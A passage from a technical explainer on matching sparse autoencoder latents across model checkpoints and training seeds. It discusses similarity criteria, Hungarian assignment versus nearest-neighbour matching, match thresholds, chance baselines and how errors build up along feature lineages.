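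The same caution applies to the checks in the cross-model studies. Lan and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated their comparison with another corpus, and also with 90,000 tokens, but those scores describe the geometry of the paired latents as a group. Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba of 0.68 on a general corpus and 0.75 on computer code. That difference is larger than the 0.04 difference, on the general corpus, between pairing Pythia with Mamba and pairing it with a second Pythia model. The comparisons ranked in the same order on both corpora, however, so conclusions about which models are more alike are safer than the correlation values.

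A study of checkpoints should use the same token positions for every comparison. Otherwise, features could seem to appear or disappear only because the text had changed. The choice of corpus also determines what counts as the "same function", since two latents that agree on every sampled position may still differ on other text.

### Cost

Storing the activations first and correlating them afterwards is impractical for large samples. For the neurons of two models over 100 million tokens, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* puts the storage needed at 36 petabytes. The study used running totals instead, based on the identity

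Pearson correlation = (Σuₜvₜ − Nūv̄) / √((Σuₜ² − Nū²)(Σvₜ² − Nv̄²))

where N is the number of positions. The program needs only the sum and the sum of squares for each latent, and the sum of products for each pair. It can update these after each batch of text and then discard the activations.

Sparsity reduces the computation needed for each update. If two dictionaries each have 32,768 latents, with 32 active at every position, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of the roughly one billion products are nonzero at any position, and the program only has to update those entries. After 20,000 positions, at most 20.5 million entries, or 1.9% of the matrix, can be nonzero. Storing only these saves most of the memory. The remaining pairs have never fired together, and their correlations are zero or slightly negative.

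Producing the activations takes most of the computation. With 768-dimensional activation vectors, encoding one position takes about 25 million multiplications per dictionary. Encoding a million positions with two dictionaries takes about 5 × 10¹³ multiplications, roughly 60 times as many as computing all the decoder cosines, and running both checkpoints adds to that. With only 20,000 positions, the encoding takes about as many multiplications as the cosines do.

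Some comparisons need no matrix because each latent's counterpart is already known. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) applies one dictionary to a model before and after compression, so each latent is compared with itself. This requires only five running totals per latent. For 16,384 latents and about 500,000 positions, about 82,000 numbers replace two tables of some 8 billion activations each. The same method works between checkpoints if they share a dictionary that still fits the later one.

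## Turning similarities into pairs

After computing the similarity matrix, researchers need a rule for choosing pairs from it. Different rules can produce different pairs from the same matrix, and so different histories for the same features.

### The assignment problem

Suppose both dictionaries have n latents, and let S(i, j) be the similarity between latent i in one and latent j in the other. A one-to-one pairing is a permutation π that gives latent i the partner π(i). The assignment problem is to find the permutation with the highest total

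S(1, π(1)) + S(2, π(2)) + … + S(n, π(n))

Three latents allow only six pairings, but 20 allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many for a program to try. The Hungarian algorithm finds a best pairing without checking them all. Paulo and Belrose use the implementation in SciPy, a Python library, where the problem is defined as minimising a sum. This is equivalent to maximising total similarity after a change of sign.

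The algorithm finds a one-to-one pairing with the highest possible total similarity, but individual pairs in it can still be poor matches. Several pairings can also tie for the highest total.

The assignment's running time grows with the cube of n, so doubling the size of both dictionaries can multiply it by eight. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents. EleutherAI reports in a blog post that SciPy took 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory for 131,000 latents. The assignment is the slowest step for the weight-based criterion, since a graphics processor can compute the cosines in a minute or two. Following one layer through seven checkpoints takes six assignments, or about two days with 131,000 latents.

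The dictionaries can differ in size. With a rectangular matrix, the algorithm pairs every latent of the smaller dictionary and leaves the surplus latents of the larger one unpaired, even if they closely resemble latents in the smaller one. In Bussmann and Leask's comparison, 879 latents of the larger dictionary had a close counterpart among the 768 of the smaller one, so a one-to-one pairing would have left at least 111 of those 879 unpaired. Even if a study trains dictionaries of the same size at every checkpoint, different numbers of latents can remain after it drops those that rarely fire, as Stecher and colleagues do.

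### Nearest-neighbour matching

A simpler rule gives each latent the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if other latents have the same partner. This matrix shows how the result can differ from Hungarian assignment:

| | Latent 1′ | Latent 2′ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing 1 with 1′ and 2 with 2′ gives a total similarity of 1.00. Pairing 1 with 2′ and 2 with 1′ gives 1.65, so Hungarian assignment chooses this pairing, even though latent 1 is closest to 1′. Under nearest-neighbour matching, latents 1 and 2 both match 1′, and 2′ is left unmatched. Some procedures accept a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour, which here leaves only the pair 1 and 1′.

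If the two dictionaries came from successive checkpoints, Hungarian assignment would give two persistent features. Nearest-neighbour matching from the earlier checkpoint to the later one would suggest that two features had merged. The mutual rule would give one persistent feature, one death and one birth. The matrix alone is not enough to determine which result is right.

Maximising the total similarity can also lose a good match if a threshold is applied afterwards. Suppose the similarities are 0.90 and 0.60 in the first row and 0.60 and 0.10 in the second. The diagonal pairs total 1.00 and the off-diagonal pairs total 1.20, so Hungarian assignment returns the two pairs at 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 then rejects both, and the match at 0.90 is lost. Setting all similarities below the threshold to zero before the assignment prevents this.

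Such conflicts seem to be rare between dictionaries trained on the same frozen model. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours because the rule takes much less computation and scores each latent separately. When they repeated the matching with Hungarian assignment, the two sets of matches had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents hardly changed between the two rules. Where a latent's nearest neighbour was closer than its Hungarian partner, Hungarian assignment had paired that neighbour with another latent. Most latents in these dictionaries apparently have either one close counterpart or none, so two latents seldom have the same close counterpart. Neither result covers dictionaries from different checkpoints, where features may split or merge more often.

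### One assignment for each criterion

The choice of criterion can matter more than the choice of rule. In this example with three latents, each cell gives the decoder cosine first and the activation correlation second:

| | Latent 1′ | Latent 2′ | Latent 3′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.01 |
| Latent 2 | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.10 |
| Latent 3 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.75 |

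The six possible pairings have these totals:

| Partners of latents 1, 2 and 3 | Total decoder cosine | Total activation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1′, 2′, 3′ | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 1′, 3′, 2′ | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| 2′, 1′, 3′ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2′, 3′, 1′ | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 3′, 1′, 2′ | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 3′, 2′, 1′ | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Both criteria pair latent 1 with 1′. Decoder cosines pair 2 with 3′ and 3 with 2′, while activation correlations pair 2 with 2′ and 3 with 3′. For each criterion, nearest-neighbour matching gives the same pairs as Hungarian assignment, so the disagreement between the criteria comes entirely from the similarity values.

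The best total exceeds the runner-up by only 0.30 for decoder cosines, compared with 1.30 for activation correlations. Raising the cosines of 2 with 2′ and 3 with 3′ by slightly more than 0.15 each would reverse the decoder result. The algorithm returns only the winning pairs, so researchers who want to know the margin have to calculate it separately.

When a study applies a cut-off, this disagreement can lead to different turnover counts. At 0.7, decoder cosines give only one match, so the study would record two deaths and two births, while activation correlations give three matches and no turnover. At 0.5, both criteria give three matches, but only one match is the same.

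Two matching criteria can disagree on individual pairs and still rank training methods the same way. *Beyond SAEs* ranked methods by how consistent their vision dictionaries were across three seeds, using three measures of consistency. The ranking was the same whether latents were paired by decoder cosine or by activations. But a lineage depends on each of its matches, not on averages over thousands of latents as a ranking does.

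### Requiring two assignments to agree

Paulo and Belrose discard matches on which two assignments disagree, although both assignments compare weights. They trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They trained each one on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and varied only the seed. For each pair of dictionaries, they ran the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder cosines and once on encoder cosines. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

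The similarities of the matched latents formed two clusters. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder assignments agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. We would expect this if the algorithm were also pairing latents that have no real counterpart. Such a latent has similarly low scores with many candidates, so small differences decide its match, and the encoder and decoder assignments may differ.

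The explanations that a language model wrote for the latents fit this account. Two latents with a cosine of 0.97 both responded to adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes". The algorithm also paired two latents with a cosine of 0.10. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other to short strings of characters inside longer, often non-English words. A language model could use the legal latent's explanation to tell active from inactive examples with an accuracy of 0.865, so that latent was not noise. An unmatched latent can therefore represent a recognisable property that the other dictionary divides up differently or lacks.

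Under this rule, the two Pythia-160M dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI's earlier post gave 53% for the same layer, dictionary size and rule. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer dictionary training increased it. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones.

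Paulo and Belrose then added seven more seeds and compared all 36 pairs of dictionaries. On average, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular latents, while other features reappear in almost every run.

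Shared initial weights can make matching look easier. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all Gemma Scope dictionaries used the same seed, and they conclude that the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers probably depend on that shared seed. A checkpoint study that reuses one seed may likewise find more matches than one that changes the seed each time, so a control experiment on a frozen model should use seeds the same way as the main study. If the seed and data are both identical, though, the control would only reproduce the same dictionary, so something else in training, such as the data order, has to vary.

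### The mean matched score

Instead of counting pairs above a threshold, Song and colleagues average the similarity of all matched pairs. Their measure, which they introduced in *Position* (2025), is

mean matched score = (1/n) × the highest total of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over all one-to-one pairings

where n is the number of latents in the smaller dictionary. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order, sign and length.

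Song and colleagues report an average score of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. This is not directly comparable to the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, because an average of 0.80 is possible with anywhere from a third to all of the pairs above 0.7. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large on a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest score. Their dictionaries do appear more consistent, since 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, but the two headline figures exaggerate the difference.

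Even unrelated dictionaries would score above zero, because the assignment selects pairs that have high similarity by chance. The score would be roughly 0.15 for 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M.

Averages also hide large differences between common and rare latents:

| Firings per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
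| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| more than 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature that becomes more common during training might therefore become easier to match, even if the model represents it equally well throughout.

### Features with no single partner

A low score can mean that a dictionary failed to find the model's features, or that there were several equally good ways to represent them. Song and colleagues demonstrated the second case with artificial data built from 80 known features. Dictionaries of 160 latents matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

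Splitting and absorption both complicate one-to-one matching. In splitting, one dictionary has a single latent for a feature and the other has several narrower ones. A one-to-one rule can match only one of the narrower latents to the broad one, so between checkpoints the rest would look like new features. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not fire on "lion" because the latent for "lion" also carries the information about its first letter. A one-to-one pairing may match general with general and specific with specific, but it does not record that the specific latent now covers cases the general latent used to cover.

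A group of latents can also lack individual counterparts because the two dictionaries describe the same subspace (the set of all combinations of certain directions) with different vectors. Suppose each dictionary has four perpendicular decoder vectors that span the same four-dimensional subspace. Each vector can have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with all four vectors in the other dictionary. Four pairings can then tie for the highest total, 2.0, and no pair comes near 0.7. Matching latent by latent would suggest that all four features had disappeared, although the subspace is identical.

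Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this effect in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if the share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, about 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Training the dictionaries for longer reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

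The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rate.

The subspaces occupied by the unstable decoder vectors recurred across dictionaries, even though the individual vectors did not. The main directions of the unstable vectors in one dictionary accounted for the unstable vectors in another almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 features confined to a single plane. Dictionaries with different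 seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than in the artificial example. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable vectors spread over 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Even a random vector has on average 60% of its squared length inside a fixed subspace with 60% of the dimensions, so some overlap between seeds is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Still, if a group of latents vanishes together in a checkpoint study, that is a reason to compare subspaces before reporting that any have died.

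### Dividing a latent among several partners

Optimal transport removes the restriction to one partner. It underlies the measure with which Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries on stories about animals and family. Let aᵢ be the mass of latent i, as a share of its dictionary's total, and bⱼ the mass of latent j in the other dictionary. A transport plan is a table of non-negative amounts P(i, j) in which

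- row i adds up to aᵢ, so latent i sends out all its mass
- column j adds up to bⱼ, so latent j receives exactly its own mass

The best plan minimises the total dissimilarity between latents' activations, weighted by the mass moved between them, plus the smoothing term. If the dictionaries are the same size, all latents have equal mass, and there is no smoothing, Hungarian assignment gives an optimal plan. Optimal transport therefore extends one-to-one matching to latents of unequal importance and to partial matches.

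Suvorikova and colleagues work out how the plan handles splitting and absorption when the latents involved are considered in isolation. If a latent splits into two that carry 70% and 30% of its squared activation, the plan divides its mass between them in the same proportions. If a specific latent absorbs the cases that account for 40% of a general latent's squared activation, the plan sends 40% of the general latent's mass to the specific latent and 60% to the general latent's reduced counterpart, as long as the smoothing is very weak. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same mass, so the fractions no longer correspond as directly to shares of squared activation.

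For example, latent 21 in one TinyStories-1M dictionary and latent 13 in another both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, the plan sent 98.75% of latent 21's mass to latent 13, but this made up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass. Both percentages describe the same amount of mass, so latent 13 must have about 1.8 times as much mass as latent 21. Even all of latent 21's mass would have made up only about 55% of latent 13's, so the remaining 45% had to come from other latents.

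The two percentages are consistent with latent 13 representing a broader feature, of which latent 21 covers about half. They are also consistent with both latents firing on exactly the same tokens, but latent 13 firing 1.34 times as strongly, which would also give it 1.8 times the mass. To distinguish these cases, a researcher also has to look at the activation similarity and at where each latent fires. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that transport fractions do not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

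Weighting by squared activation reduces the influence of weak latents but does not remove it. In dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents, the weakest latents held about 10% of the mass but accounted for 28% to 40% of the total transport cost. The strongest held about half of the mass but accounted for only 16% to 29% of the cost. The overall comparison can therefore look poor even when most of the strongly active latents have good counterparts.

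*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses optimal transport one step earlier, to calculate the distance between two latents from the activation vectors on which each one fires. It then matches each latent to the nearest one, so each still gets a single partner. The transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues instead lets a lineage branch, which suits features that split or merge. They tested it only on dictionaries for frozen models, but because it compares latents only by their activations, it could connect dictionaries from different checkpoints without aligning their coordinates.

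## Thresholds for accepting a match

Because Hungarian assignment also pairs latents that have no counterpart, a study without a threshold can miss turnover. If 1,000 features disappear between two checkpoints and 1,000 unrelated ones form, the study would report no births or deaths. Choosing a threshold is easy when the similarities form two clusters, as they did for Paulo and Belrose, and harder when they are spread evenly.

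### Thresholds in use

Most studies use a threshold of 0.7. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, applied it to both the weight-based and activation-based criteria. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and counted the latents that had a match in every larger dictionary.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, fitted thresholds to the results of an experiment. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations of a vision model, separately removed its partner's, and compared the two changes in the model's output. The pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. The thresholds that best predicted a pass were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine.

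| Study | Dictionaries compared | Similarity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different seeds | Decoder and encoder cosine | 0.7 on both |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Different seeds | Decoder cosine | 0.7 |
| Delisle and Tan | Different seeds | Decoder cosine | 0.7 |
| Peng and colleagues | Different sizes or training data | Decoder cosine or Pearson correlation | 0.7 |
| Li | Different seeds | Decoder and encoder cosine | 0.96 and 0.71 |
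| Stecher and colleagues | Successive checkpoints | Pearson correlation | 0.5 |

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46° apart, and projecting either onto the other preserves only 49% of its squared length. Similarly, if two activation profiles have a correlation of 0.7, each accounts for 49% of the variance in the other. At a correlation of 0.5, each accounts for 25%.

The same threshold is not equally strict for decoder cosine and activation correlation. In their dictionaries of 4,096 latents for a Gemini embedding model, Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of latents persisted in all larger dictionaries by decoder cosine, but only 59.7% by correlation. For a Nemotron model, the figures were 69.4% and 66.4%. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that neither similarity constrains the other, so no conversion between the two scales can make their thresholds equally strict.

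Li gives a formula that shows what the two similarities imply together. Suppose one latent's contribution to the activations replaces another's. If both decoder vectors have length one, the relative squared error is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the uncentred cosine of the activation profiles, and r is the ratio of their sizes. Even with the most favourable r, the error cannot fall below 1 − (cρ)². A pair that scores exactly 0.7 on both scales therefore leaves at least 76% of the squared contribution unreproduced. To bring the error down to 25%, the product cρ has to be at least 0.87, so c and ρ must each be at least that high.

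The experiment also suggests that 0.7 is lenient. In one setting, 512 of 2,560 matched pairs had both cosines above 0.7, and 208 of those failed the output test. None of the remaining 2,048 pairs passed. The threshold helped reject bad pairs, but passing it did not show that two latents were interchangeable. The stricter values come from a frozen model, and a decoder threshold of 0.96 could reject many true matches between checkpoints if directions drift.

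### Similarity by chance

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Matching searches for the best of many candidates, however, so the relevant chance level is higher. The best of N random candidates has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

For 32,768 candidates, this gives a cosine of 0.16, slightly above the typical value of 0.15. Even the best of the billion or so pairs between two such dictionaries would reach only about 0.22. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore too high to have arisen by chance among evenly spread directions.

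Real decoder vectors are not spread evenly, but a small group of latents that point the same way barely changes the average absolute cosine over all pairs. Within dictionaries for 512-dimensional activations, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports averages of 0.028 to 0.043, close to the 0.035 expected of random directions.

The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan studied can produce such groups. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with the dominant direction, that shared component alone contributes 0.36 to their similarity. At 0.84 each, they would pass a threshold of 0.7 even if the rest of their vectors were perpendicular. Delisle and Tan matched the 50 most important latents in a pair of GPT-2 dictionaries, then removed the dominant component from their decoder vectors. The remaining vectors had an average cosine of only 0.165, while the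 best of 3,072 random directions (the dictionary size) would reach about 0.13. The chance level therefore has to be measured on real dictionaries.

For correlations, the chance level depends on how often latents fire, because a single shared token can be enough to match two rare latents. The following table assumes 20,000 token positions and 32,768 candidates that fire independently, equally often and with equal strength:

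| Firings per latent | Shared firings needed for a correlation of about 0.5 or more | Expected accidental partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 5 | below 10⁻⁹ |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a match if the latent fired only twice, but strong evidence if it fired ten times. Stecher and colleagues require at least 100 firings, which rules out such chance correlations as long as the activations are fairly even.

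A single strong activation can make two unrelated latents correlate. Suppose a latent fires 99 times with strength 1 and once with strength 10. The strong activation accounts for about half of the sum of squared activations. Two such latents have a correlation of about 0.5 if their peaks coincide, even if they share no other position. The probability that a given pair's peaks coincide by chance is 1 in 20,000, but two dictionaries with 800 active latents each form 640,000 pairs. If all the latents were this uneven, about 32 pairs would share a peak by chance.

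### Why agreement between assignments is not enough

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement between encoder and decoder assignments cannot replace a threshold.

They trained dictionaries on activations from three frozen models: Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. For each type of dictionary, a reference run used 500 million activations, while smaller runs kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the stream. They then matched each smaller run to the reference with the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, which requires the same partner in both assignments and both cosines above 0.7. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

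| Activations used | Same partner in both assignments | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million activations, the two assignments agreed for two-thirds of the latents, although the average decoder cosine of the matched pairs was only 0.454. An assignment depends on how candidates compare with one another, so both assignments can select a candidate with a cosine of 0.3 if the alternatives are worse. For example, both matched a latent for medical terms with a latent for mathematical expressions and code, a pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6.

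Shared initial weights may have raised the agreement further. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the initial weights were independent. If the runs started from the same weights, latents may have matched the same partner partly because they kept some of their starting direction.

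The effect of dataset size is also hard to isolate. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of optimisation steps fixed. With batches of 2,048, however, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, their low match rates may partly reflect shorter training.

Their appendix gives the share of BatchTopK latents that match at three thresholds, again requiring the same partner in both assignments:

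| Model | Activations used | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 million | 31.8% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 50 million | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 million | 34.2% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 million | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |

With ten times as much data, the matched share roughly doubles at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.7, it grows about ninefold for Pythia-160M and sixteenfold for Qwen3-8B. The share grows at every threshold, but the size of the increase depends mostly on the threshold. A claim that features turn over many times faster early in training than later could depend on the threshold in the same way.

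The table also shows no natural cut-off. For Pythia-160M at 50 million activations, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the share by 23 percentage points, and raising it to 0.7 lowers it by another 23. ReLU dictionaries can be less sensitive to the threshold. For Qwen3-8B at 5 million activations, the share falls only from 22.9% at 0.5 to 18.6% at 0.7.

### How errors accumulate along a lineage

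A lineage stays unbroken only if its feature is matched at every step. If a procedure matches 80% of the surviving features at each step, and its misses are independent, 33% of the features that last through five steps will have unbroken lineages. Raising that to 80% would require matching almost 96% at each step.

If matching has a 20% chance of missing a persistent feature at each of five steps, the feature's record will have one break on average. Each break adds a false death and a false birth.

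Misses are probably not independent, so fewer latents are lost than independence would predict, but the losses are concentrated in certain latents. Peng and colleagues found matches for 87% of latents between two dictionaries of 4,096 latents with different seeds. Five independent comparisons at that rate would leave 50%, yet 72.6% of the latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The comparison is rough because larger dictionaries also offer more candidates, but it suggests that the same latents fail repeatedly. Many of these latents fire rarely. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, firing frequency alone distinguished persistent latents from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Long lineages may therefore overrepresent features that fire often.

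False or partial matches accumulate too. If the correlations at two successive steps are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the first and last latents can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If two successive matches each have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the first and last latents can be as low as −0.5. Sparse activations cannot produce strongly negative correlations, but they can easily produce correlations near zero. Suppose the first latent fires on 100 mentions of rivers, the second on the same mentions and 100 mentions of lakes, and the third only on the lakes. If all the activations are equally strong, each successive pair has a correlation of about 0.71, but the first and third latents never fire together.

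The same formula applies to cosines, so two successive decoder cosines of 0.7 allow the first and last directions to be perpendicular. Guaranteeing a similarity of 0.5 after five steps would require a cosine of at least cos(60°/5), or 0.978, at each step. This is the worst case, and most chains should end with a higher similarity.

Comparing the first and last latents in a lineage directly would show how far it has moved. Peng and colleagues avoid chains of matches by comparing each dictionary separately with every larger one. The activation-based criterion allows the same check between distant checkpoints without aligning their coordinates. A low score shows that the first and last latents no longer have the same function, but it does not prove that one of the matches between them was wrong, because the feature may have changed gradually.

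### Calibrating the threshold

The share of latents that match across checkpoints means little without an upper and a lower reference value. The upper reference is the share that match between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

The share of latents that match between seeds varies too much to use a figure from another study. With a decoder threshold of 0.7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of other dictionaries on average, while Delisle and Tan found matches for 44% to 68% of latents, depending on the model. For Peng and colleagues, the share was 92% with 512 latents but only 54.5% with 32,768. Of the latents in their 32,768-latent dictionary, 48.5% persisted in both larger dictionaries. This is close to the 54.5% that matched between seeds, though it would look low without that comparison.

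The reference also gives a rough estimate of how many features persisted. Suppose 60% of latents match between seeds on one checkpoint, and 45% match between neighbouring checkpoints. If persistent features match at the same rate as features in general, and vanished ones never match, then 45/60 = 75% of the features persisted. This estimate is too high if persistent features are more common than others and therefore easier to match. Separate references for common and rare latents would reduce the error. Each checkpoint also needs its own seed pair, because dictionaries may be less reproducible at one than at the other.

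When Stecher and colleagues repeated a whole study with new seeds, the number of long-lived lineages varied by at most 12%. However, similar totals do not show that individual matches are correct.

A reference from independent seeds does not suit dictionaries that share a training history. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compares successive dictionary checkpoints from a single training run on Pythia-160M. The average decoder cosine of matched latents stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, even where their activation profiles were unrelated. A threshold of 0.7 would have accepted nearly every pair.

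To get a lower reference for the activation-based criterion, the researcher shuffles the token positions in one dictionary's activation profiles, using the same order for all its latents, and then repeats the assignment and applies the same threshold. This preserves how often and how strongly each latent fires but destroys any real correspondence. If 6,000 pairs pass on the real data and 300 pass after shuffling, chance could account for roughly 5% of the accepted matches. Shuffling whole documents of equal length instead of single positions also preserves bursts of activity within a text. A stricter version swaps only positions that hold the same token, so any remaining similarity comes from the token itself rather than its context.

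Shuffling positions doesn't affect a cosine between weights, so the weight-based criterion needs another control. Li trained some dictionaries with decoder vectors fixed at random values, and others on random data with the same covariance as the real activations. None of the 9,600 pairs involving dictionaries with fixed decoders passed the output test, and only one of the 5,120 involving random-data dictionaries did. The random-data control is more useful for measuring chance cosines because it keeps the uneven spread of the activations while removing their other structure. Li also randomly exchanged partners among matched latents, and none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed. This exchange omits the search for the best partner, so it would understate the similarities that an assignment can find by chance.

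A study can then repeat all three comparisons (neighbouring checkpoints, seed pair and shuffled control) over a range of thresholds. Peng and colleagues tested values from 0.5 to 0.8 for both criteria. Stecher and colleagues varied the number of checkpoints that a lineage had to span, but kept the correlation threshold at 0.5. A ranking that holds over the whole range is more reliable than the share matched at any single threshold. When Li raised the permitted output error from 10% to 50%, the share of passing pairs rose from 7.5% to 16.3% in one setting and from 61.1% to 74.9% in another, but the ranking of the settings did not change.

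## Where the two criteria disagree on a fixed model

On a frozen model, any disagreement between the two criteria must come from how the dictionaries represent the model's features. Across checkpoints, the same disagreements can be mistaken for changes in the model. In the examples below, activation similarity is the uncentred cosine of two activation profiles, the measure Suvorikova and colleagues use, except where a Pearson correlation is specified.

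### Agreement between close pairs

Bussmann and Leask found a strong correlation among similar latents, which suggests that the criteria usually agree about close counterparts. In one pair with a decoder cosine of 0.99, both latents fired strongly on the word "with" and promoted similar next tokens, but the examples that activated each latent most strongly overlapped only partly.

A low decoder cosine can also correctly indicate that a dictionary lacks a feature. Bussmann and Leask's GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents had a latent for "make sure", while the nearest latent in their 768-latent dictionary, at a cosine of 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". Where the "make sure" latent fired, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere and the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher, so the smaller dictionary apparently lacked the feature.

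The two criteria agree on close pairs but disagree across whole dictionaries. In the TinyStories-1M dictionaries of Suvorikova and colleagues, about 30% of latents had a counterpart with an activation similarity of at least 0.7, but only 1.1% had one with a decoder cosine that high. The nearest decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.435, not far above the roughly 0.3 expected of random directions in such a small space. Frequent firing explains part of the gap. With 16 of 64 latents active at each position, two unrelated latents of average frequency have an activation similarity of about 0.25.

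Peng and colleagues found the opposite in their embedding models, where more latents passed a threshold of 0.7 on decoder cosine than on correlation, so neither criterion is stricter in general.

### How one similarity can be 1 and the other 0

Suvorikova and colleagues use two constructions to prove that neither similarity constrains the other. The first places all activation vectors on one line, x = zg, where g is a direction of length one and z ≥ 0 is the strength. One latent covers weak values and another covers strong ones:

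h₁ = z if z ≤ 2, and 0 otherwise

h₂ = z if z > 2, and 0 otherwise

Both decoder vectors equal g, so the decoder cosine is 1. The latents never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0, but their contributions still add up to x at every position. If two dictionaries each contain both latents, the weak latent of one and the strong latent of the other form the mismatched pair.

The proof allows any non-negative activation function, but an ordinary ReLU latent could not produce h₁, because its response along a line has the form max(0, αz + b), which cannot rise until z = 2 and then fall to zero. ReLU latents can produce the earlier example of separate latents for English and French text, because the activation vectors also encode the language. Suppose a direction u, perpendicular to g, has a coefficient of 1 in English text and −1 in French. An encoder vector g + Mu with bias −M then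 gives z in English and z − 2M in French, which ReLU sets to zero if M is large enough. The encoder vector g − Mu with the same bias does the reverse.

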